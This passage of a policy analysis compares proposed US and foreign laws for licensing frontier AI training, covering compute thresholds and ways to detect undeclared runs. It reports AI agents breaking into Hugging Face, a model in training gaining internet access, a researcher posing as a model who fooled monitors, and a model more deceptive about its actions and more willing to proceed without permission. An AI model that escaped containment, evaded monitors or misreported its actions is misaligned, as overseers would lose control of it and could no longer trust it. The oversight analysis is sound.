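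Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 June. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has until 11 June to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses on 16 July at the latest, so to keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order by then, backed by written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, so one that starts on 16 July runs until 14 October. Each renewal lasts up to another 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until a final order exists, it can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could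 cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

Because of these time limits, a developer stopped under the FRONTIER Act can start again unless the Secretary keeps proving the case for stopping it, whereas a licensee at a hold point must wait until it persuades the regulator. The Act's approach is fairer to a company whose model is safe, but much less useful against a danger that nobody can yet prove.

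The attack on Hugging Face shows the difference. OpenAI connected the suspicious activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. The bill would have required the company to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model, so the Secretary would have heard by about 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. A verifier with access to OpenAI's systems might have noticed the warnings in June. But the Secretary would then have had to find that an internal test of hacking skills posed an imminent risk of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, which would have been very hard to show in June.

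The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the June export controls were repeated on that ground, they would be unenforceable. An official who gave another reason, such as keeping the technology from China, might argue that the clause did not apply.

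The bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The auditing clause mentions rules that make a developer obtain certification, registration "or other approval as a condition of" training a model. This clause would probably be an obstacle for a state that wanted its own training licence, and the bill would not create a federal one.

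Two related proposals also rely on stopping a model after someone has noticed the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Anthropic's October draft would leave the decision to a judge. That protects companies better against a hostile administration, but the government would have to win its case while the model was still running.

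### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

In September 2025, two years after proposing their licensing framework, U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, where government testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to break a model's safeguards. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, it covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Secretary of Energy could change that definition only with Congress's approval.

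Nobody could release a covered system without taking part in the programme and giving the Secretary whatever was requested, which could include the code, the training data and the model file itself. The minimum fine is $1 million a day. The bill therefore contains a general ban on release, but a developer can lift it by cooperating, even if its model does badly in the tests. If the testers found that a model readily helped people to attack power stations, they would say so in a formal report and recommend ways to contain the model, but the bill would give them no power to keep it off the market. The company would still decide whether to release the model, though it might well hold it back after such a report for fear of lawsuits or bad press.

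The duty to take part begins well before release. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to initiate a training run, so the Secretary could ask for information during the run. The duty would have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype if it was large enough, but the ban would not have, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company.

Within 360 days, the Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Starting with a temporary programme is sensible if there is time, since the government would learn to test models before it had to judge them. But a permanent system would need another act of Congress, and models could change a great deal in the meantime.

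### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, first tried to restrict data centres. S. 4214, a bill his office published in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres that are larger than 20 megawatts and use high-powered or liquid-cooled equipment. The 50,000 chips of the imaginary run would need well over 20 megawatts. The halt would last until Congress passed laws meeting several conditions, including that the federal government review and approve AI products before release. The bill would hold back the industry's growth to get a licensing law passed, but would not itself license anything.

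In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the licensing system itself. Their bill, H.R. 10538, is the one Wilkins described as a permit system. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported its introduction on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause development of other advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise any development after the pause.

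Press accounts differ on what a company would then need permission to do. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* mentions only federal approval before deployment, which would let companies train models without permission once the pause ended. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, draws on the bill's text and its official section-by-section summary, and reports that a company would need a charter from the department before building or selling advanced AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a company would first need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and then approval of each model before deployment.

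The accounts are consistent if H.R. 10538 requires two permissions, which is the most likely reading. A company would need a charter before it could lawfully train an advanced model, and approval before it could release the finished model. The charter is issued to the company, and none of these accounts describes a separate application for each training run. The bill is therefore closer to a training licence than anything else before Congress, but it doesn't seem to be one in the strict sense.

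The department would have other ways to intervene during a run. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, says the department would monitor frontier systems at all stages of their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down. Wilkins adds that the secretary would have complete access to a company's digital and physical infrastructure, and Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. This is closer to the British power to halt construction than to a hold point.

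"Advanced" would initially mean trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold the EU uses, and the secretary could change it as the technology changed. The EU requires developers that cross the threshold to notify the Commission, whereas this bill would make it illegal to cross it without a charter. A company could lose its authorisation, its intellectual property and other assets. Individuals could face a ten-year ban from the industry or up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

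Two features of the bill could cause trouble. One is the pause, which would begin at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. As Stan describes it, the bill sets no date for this. If Congress were slow to fund the department, or the Senate slow to confirm its leaders, the whole industry would have to wait, including companies that could meet any reasonable standard.

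The other is the upper limit. Nobody could get a charter to build superintelligence, so officials would have to distinguish it from the advanced AI they could permit. The sponsors' early summary defined superintelligence as a system that matched or exceeded human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the summary's definition might have banned a product already on the market. As Stan reports it, the bill's text sets a narrower test, that a system beats humans in most domains or tasks, but also covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment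 of humanity. An official considering a charter would still have to apply these definitions to models that did not yet exist.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Stage | Who decides | Can the authority refuse beforehand? | Does the power expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice around the start of training; enforcement once the model is on the market | The developer, subject to later action by the Commission | No | No |
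| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Mainly release | The developer | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Mainly release, from January 2027 | The developer | No | No |
| China's filing rules | A public service that could sway opinion | Release | Cyberspace Administration | Yes, in practice | No |
| US executive practice in 2026 | No published test | Release | The administration | Only by pressure or by using other laws | Any president could drop it |
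| S. 2938 (bill) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Testing can begin during training; the ban covers release | The developer, after tests by the Energy Department | Only if the developer does not cooperate | After seven years |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for richer developers | Development, internal use and release | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | No | The power does not; orders lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary acts again |
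| H.R. 10538 (bill) | 10²⁵ FLOP, adjustable | Development, then release | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes, at both stages | The pause ends when the department is ready |

### Congress after the November elections

In September, the Los Angeles Times said H.R. 10538 was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances have improved since the November elections. Wilkins wrote afterwards that Democrats would have a majority in the incoming Congress and that the bill was gaining support, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez now among those pushing it. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda on the first day. Wilkins could not say whether more moderate Democrats would agree.

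The bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and start over in committee.

After that, most bills face a filibuster in the Senate, where opponents can block a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. A licensing bill would therefore need Republican votes even with a Democratic majority. It would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, and his term runs until January 2029.

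The president may not object to holding models back, since his administration did so in June. But even a modest bill could be unwelcome in the White House, because a statute would bring published standards, deadlines and court review, and the FRONTIER Act would take away some of the freedom his officials used against Anthropic.

The bills with Republican sponsors have the best chance of passing. Hawley and Obernolte have each sponsored one, as has Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu. ExecutiveGov reported that ten House members from both parties had urged their leaders in September to speed up the pending oversight bills. A law that let the government test models, or stop one in an emergency, could plausibly get 60 votes in the Senate. A requirement to get permission before training probably could not, at least before 2029, unless an accident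 much worse than the one at Hugging Face changed Republicans' minds.

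## Which training runs should need a licence, and could unlicensed runs be found?

A licensing law has to define which training runs it covers. AI laws and bills so far mainly use a compute threshold, either 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU or 10²⁶ in most American measures. The higher threshold is roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

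### Estimating a run before it starts

A developer can estimate its training compute from two quantities that it has to choose anyway. One is N, the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. The other is D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the American threshold.

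Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only the active ones. If the model above had 10¹² parameters but used only a tenth of them for each token, the training run would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is far below the American threshold, although the model file would be just as large.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a version of this formula and a second method based on hardware. In the second method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually achieve. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At about 40% of its peak it performs 4 × 10¹⁴, the speed of the chips in the imaginary run. An authority could compare the two estimates and ask for an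 explanation if, for example, a developer declared 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula but had booked enough chips for 3 × 10²⁶.

The Commission expects developers to make the estimate before the main run starts, and it accepts an error of up to 30%. That margin is acceptable for a notification but too wide for a licence. If licences were required above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that honestly expected to use 8 × 10²⁵ could end up using 1.04 × 10²⁶ and accidentally train a model illegally. The law could require an application whenever the estimate was above about 7.7 × 10²⁵, or require the developer to stop and apply before crossing the threshold.

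### Why regulators like compute

When a regulator decides whether a training run needs a licence, there is no model to test yet. Compute is one of the few things the regulator and the developer can both know at that stage, because the developer already has a budget and a plan. It can also be measured afterwards, since cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour.

Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold would not affect most people. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can afford frontier runs, and that each does only one or two a year. A small agency could therefore examine all of these runs.

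Compute is less closely connected to danger. As developers add compute, a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly, but its practical abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, for example, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that their scores jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. This unpredictability is partly an argument for a compute line, because a regulator can apply one without anticipating how a model might fail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests for dangerous abilities cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of.

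Compute is still only a stand-in for ability, which is itself a stand-in for danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a definition with two layers of stand-ins can easily drift from its purpose, and this has already started to happen.

### How the line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ after three years. It would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, and about 4.6 × 10²³ if they became 6 times as efficient. Nobody knows the rate precisely, and it probably differs between abilities,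 but any of these rates would put the model below even the EU's threshold by 2029.

The largest runs are also growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs would be 64 times larger after three years. A licensing threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would cover many more runs than its drafters intended, and would still miss some models as capable as the ones they were worried about.

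Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on what the licence is for. A threshold meant to guard against a particular ability, such as breaking into hospital networks, should fall as that ability takes less compute to train, unless hospitals improve their defences. If the concern is surprises from models larger than any before, the threshold should rise with the largest runs. Legislators often set a single threshold to address both concerns.

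The definition of training compute also matters, especially in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model with 10¹² active parameters has used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on predicting text. It then generates 10¹³ tokens while attempting tasks and learns from half of them. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from one takes six, so these steps add 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10²⁶. The run crosses the American threshold only in its last phase, when the model has begun to act on computers. The FRONTIER Act would cover this run, but a rule that counted only the first phase would miss it. The European Commission also counts the computation spent on generating private training data, including any data the developer throws away.

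In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which can give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability with relatively little compute. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the larger model toward the smaller model's total. This makes sense if the larger model was already under supervision. A licence for the larger model could then extend to any model that its developer distilled from it. The exclusion is harder to justify if the larger model belongs to a foreign company that the authority can't reach.

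Compute used to run a model doesn't count, even though a model often does better if it can work on a problem for longer or make several attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found that none of them imposes any duty based on this kind of computation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so regardless of the damage they did, none of their computation would have counted towards the EU's threshold.

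GPT-5 is the most awkward example for a licensing threshold based on training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind major models, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was better at most tasks. A threshold set between the two would have required a licence for GPT-4.5 but not for the more capable GPT-5. Compute and ability are still linked in general, but this case shows how far one company can depart from that pattern within a few months.

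### Other ways to draw the line

A relative definition does not go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly asks whether a model outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. But a developer planning a run would have to guess how good its competitors' models would be when it finished. A model would also escape the rule once it was more than a year behind, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

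Capability tests are closest to what the public cares about, but they come too late to decide who needs permission to start training. They are also easier to dispute, because testers have no standard method and can disagree in good faith, a model that fails a test may still have the ability, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests. California's legislators tried a compromise in May 2024, in an early version of SB 1047, the state's failed AI safety bill. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. A developer can make that forecast before training.

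The final version of SB 1047 replaced the forecast with a cost test, so a model had to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that changing "or" to "and" meant the law would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper, whereas the early version would have expanded to include efficient models. If a 10²⁶ run costs $140 million today, a one-third fall in the price of computing would cut its cost to about $93 million, and the law would no longer cover it.

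A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects small firms, but it measures the developer's size rather than the model's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts advising the state, found general thresholds of this kind undesirable. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it has sold anything. The FRONTIER Act has this gap, because a developer with little revenue does not count as "large", however much it spends.

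An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose Congress set a line in 2026 and algorithms then became 3 times as efficient each year until 2029, when five developers are planning runs:

- A large company plans its next flagship model, at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
- A start-up with rich investors and no revenue plans a general-purpose model at 10²⁷.
- A small firm plans an efficient general-purpose model at 2 × 10²⁵, which should be about as able as a 5 × 10²⁶ model from 2026.
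- A university group plans a biology model at 10²⁴ that could help someone design a dangerous germ.
- Another large company plans a harmless weather model at 2 × 10²⁶.

| Trigger | Flagship | Start-up | Efficient model | Biology model | Weather model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line of 10²⁶ | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught, unless the law covers only general-purpose models |
| Line that the agency has lowered to 10²⁵ | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | As above |
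| Within a year of the best general-purpose model | Caught | Probably caught | Missed | Missed | Left alone |
| Capability tests | Caught after training starts | Caught after training starts | Caught after training starts | Caught only if the tests cover biology | Left alone |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 10²⁶ for general-purpose models, 10²³ for biology, or a decision by the agency | Caught | Caught | Caught if the agency hears of it in time | Caught | Left alone |

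The combination in the last row does best. Its threshold for biology models comes from Executive Order 14110, which set it at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A regulator might struggle to check how much of a model's data was biological, but leaving such models out would be worse. The agency's decision has a counterpart in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute. The EU also lets a developer argue that a model over the threshold is not among the most advanced, but the developer bears the burden of proof.

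Designation is less useful for a licence than for duties that begin at release. An agency can't designate a run it hasn't heard of, and it would be unfair to punish a developer for starting a run that was legal at the time. A lower tier would help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that has two tiers. Developers of smaller models would register and run standard tests, while developers of larger ones would submit a safety plan and wait for a permit. With registration at 10²⁵ and licensing at 10²⁶, the agency would know about the small firm's efficient model in advance and could require a licence before the run began.

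Any compute threshold also needs a rule for people who modify someone else's model. The FRONTIER Act adds the original run's compute to that of later changes. Read literally, this could make a hobbyist who slightly adjusts a published model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations the developer of a frontier model, though the hobbyist would escape the duties that apply only to large developers. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that under the EU guidelines, a modifier normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute, here 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU rule is much more practical for a licence. It would miss someone who used little compute to strip the safeguards from a published model, but a licensing agency would be unlikely to find that person anyway. The agency would do better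 to consider that risk before it let the original developer publish the model.

### Who can move the line

In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament and the member states can block but do not have to pass. It has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The July 2026 text of the law still has 10²⁵ (European Commission, *Article 51*).

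Only California's legislature can change the threshold in SB 53. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and recommends changes, which the legislature can ignore. This gives companies certainty but makes every revision a new political fight.

The FRONTIER Act, in the version Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the strangest of the three because it lets the Under Secretary raise the line but not lower it. Yet it tells the Under Secretary to choose the line that best separates dangerous models from the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, and more efficient algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the line. An official who became convinced in 2029 that a 4 × 10²⁴ run was dangerous would have to ask Congress for a new law. This limit does stop an agency from extending its reach to smaller and smaller firms,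 which is a reasonable concern. Congress could get much the same protection by allowing reductions down to a fixed floor, or by making reductions lapse unless it approved them within a year.

The bill also delays any change for at least 180 days after the final rule. The delay does no harm when the threshold is being raised, but a reduction might need to take effect sooner. Congress can authorise an agency to issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards.

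Trahan may change the bill's approach. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her revision would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The trigger for these duties would depend on what the developer is doing, so better algorithms wouldn't make it obsolete. It would be harder to apply, because most AI developers already use AI to write code, and officials would have to decide how much human involvement was too little.

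### Finding a run that nobody declared

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the threshold rules it examined, including the EU's and those in Biden's executive order, rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them or to find unreported runs. A licence requirement gives developers a stronger reason to hide a run than a notification requirement does, because a licence can be refused.

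A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be hard to hide because of its size. It would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power needs of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, so 29,000 would need about 35 megawatts. Buying or renting the chips, supplying the electricity and running the machines all leave evidence.

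Chip sales are the best place to start, because few companies make advanced AI chips and they know their first customers. A register of sales and resales would show who could carry out a large run, but not what the chips were doing, and it would become less accurate as chips changed hands. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that US officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over suspected smuggling of restricted chips. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

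A developer may rent chips instead of buying them. Cloud companies already know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so they could calculate the most compute a customer could have used for training and report anyone who came near the licensing threshold without a licence. They would also have to verify customers' identities, as banks do. The Commerce Department proposed a rule like this for foreign customers in January 2024, and in November 2026 it issued an interim rule to deal with Chinese developers renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. These checks would not cover a company that trains on its own chips, as several of the largest developers do.

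Electricity use is a poor way to find an unknown data centre. Many ordinary data centres draw 35 megawatts, which is well above the limit in Sanders's data-centre bill, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that smaller sites would not stand out at all. It recommends tracking chips instead.

Electricity use is more informative at a data centre the authority already knows about, where the owner claims only to be serving customers. In training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving customers produces a much less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training,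 the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The meter can sit outside the building and needs to take only two readings a second.

These results are promising but come entirely from simulated data. The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off. It judges five minutes of data at a time, or 288 periods a day, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three alarms a day at a data centre that wasn't training a model. An authority would have to look for a pattern that lasted for hours, and Kimpson and colleagues do combine readings over a day to reduce false alarms. The meter also couldn't distinguish a licensed run from an unlicensed one at a site that trains models all year.

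Inspectors could settle many of these doubts. They can count the chips to get an upper limit on what the site could have trained, and compare job records with electricity bills. The model file shows how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens the developer trained it on, so for that number inspectors would depend on logs that the company controls. Unannounced visits and a duty to keep records would make the logs harder to falsify.

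Employees can reveal things that no meter or inspector would detect, such as a deliberately low estimate or an undeclared run. A run on 29,000 chips involves many people, including engineers, data staff and accountants. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, though they may not have recognised how serious the signs were. Employees elsewhere may not know whether their company has a licence. But a confidential reporting line, with protection against dismissal and perhaps a reward, costs very little compared with the other methods.

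Together, these methods would probably be enough against a company that wants to sell its model. Its customers, investors and competitors would wonder where the model came from, and the company would risk its whole business to avoid applying for a licence. A secret run makes more sense for a developer that plans to use the model only internally, or for a government.

### What happens as the runs shrink

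Better algorithms complicate detection as well as the choice of threshold. If the authority lowered the threshold to keep up with them, it would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. The table shows what a developer would need in 2029 to match a 10²⁶ run from 2026, using the same chips for 100 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed in 2029 | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 35 MW |
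| 2.5 times | 1,800 | 2.2 MW |
| 3 times | 1,100 | 1.3 MW |
| 6 times | 130 | 0.2 MW |

Newer chips would reduce the power further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' energy efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. An authority could plausibly keep track of every cluster of 29,000 chips in the country. It could perhaps manage clusters of 1,100, but this would place a much greater burden on businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Supervising every cluster of 130 would be hopeless and rather oppressive. A training licence is therefore best at controlling the first models to reach a new level of ability. Within a few years others will be able to reach the same level with far fewer chips, so the licence is useful mainly for the time it gives everyone else to prepare.

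Developers may also be able to spread one run over several sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and anything trainable below the threshold is safe. Dispersed training could undermine monitoring even when total compute stays high. The authority could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, asking internet providers to watch for unusual data traffic, or relying on intelligence agencies. All of these are more intrusive than a register of large data centres, and a skilled adversary might still evade them.

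A country cannot enforce its licence on training runs abroad, but it could ban the sale within its borders of models trained there without an equivalent licence. The EU already applies its rules to any model on its market. A ban would influence companies that want the sales, but not a foreign government or a developer that keeps its model to itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests supplying the newest chips only to those who accept oversight. This could work well while the best chips are scarce and come from a few friendly countries, but a government that could make its own would have little reason to agree.

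## What could a developer prove before training begins?

A company that wants to build a reactor can show the authority drawings of it. An AI developer applying for a training licence has no equivalent, because the training run itself determines how the model works. Before the run, the authority can check the developer's data centre, staff and plan, but the developer can only forecast the model's abilities and behaviour. An application should separate what can be checked from what is forecast, so that an excellent security report doesn't distract the authority from a poorly supported forecast about the model.

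### What the authority can test in advance

Security is the most familiar thing a developer could prove. The authority can test it by hiring skilled hackers and burglars to try to steal a dummy file from the data centre. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for AI developers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company in 2024 had reached even the third level, which would probably be enough to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee.

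A developer can test containment in a similar way, by having its best existing models try to break it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The obvious weakness is that the new model may be better at hacking than the models that tested its containment. Testing can also miss ordinary mistakes. On 20 September 2026, after weeks of work to harden its research systems, OpenAI found that a model in training had gained limited internet access through a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

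Monitoring worked better that day: OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also simulated the July incident and found that its improved monitors would have raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The simulation result is encouraging, but the designers knew which attack they were looking for.

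Outsiders give monitors a harder test. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR and Redwood Research also found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring and had not verified the company's fixes when they published their findings, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

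The authority can also check that the developer is able to stop. OpenAI has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but deciding to give the order takes much longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would have been quick enough in July, but a faster model might have to be stopped sooner. An unannounced drill at three on a Sunday morning would show whether the staff can meet these times, and would be better evidence of their competence than their CVs.

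### What a scaling law predicts

For the model itself, the developer's best tool is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's size and training data to its errors in predicting text. DeepMind researchers published a well-known version in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other constants determine how fast the error falls as the model and its data grow. DeepMind estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though a developer would fit its own values from a series of small models.

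The imaginary run of 50,000 chips spends its first 80 days predicting text. This is enough computation to train a model with 1.2 × 10¹² parameters on 1.92 × 10¹³ tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 1.80. A trial model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data would need 1% of the computation, or about 19 hours on the same chips, and should reach 1.91. The developer can therefore train the small model, check that it reaches 1.91, and forecast 1.80 for the large one with some confidence. If the large model's loss then differs greatly from the forecast, either something has gone wrong with the run or the developer understands it less well than it claimed.

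But no one can tell from a loss of 1.80 whether the model can break into a hospital's network. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and it can fall slowly while one ability improves suddenly, as arithmetic did in GPT-3. The formula also covers only text prediction, so it can't be used to predict the effects of the 20 days of reinforcement learning that follow.

Behaviour is even harder to forecast. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want from it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and more willing to continue without permission. OpenAI knows more about its models than any authority would, and it discovered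 this by testing the finished model.

OpenAI nevertheless wants to base common safety thresholds partly on text prediction. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company proposed that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity is e^L, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In the example, it falls from 6.7 for the trial model to 6.1 for the large one.

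Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. An authority could solve the verification problem by keeping a secret collection of text and measuring every model's perplexity on it, but the results still wouldn't reflect the gains from reasoning.

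The authority can also check the developer's past forecasts. Suppose that before its previous run, the developer predicted a range of scores for each of 20 ability tests, with 80% confidence in each range. About 16 of the results should have fallen within their ranges. If only nine did, the authority should give the new forecasts little weight and insist on more checks during the run.

### How a safety case works

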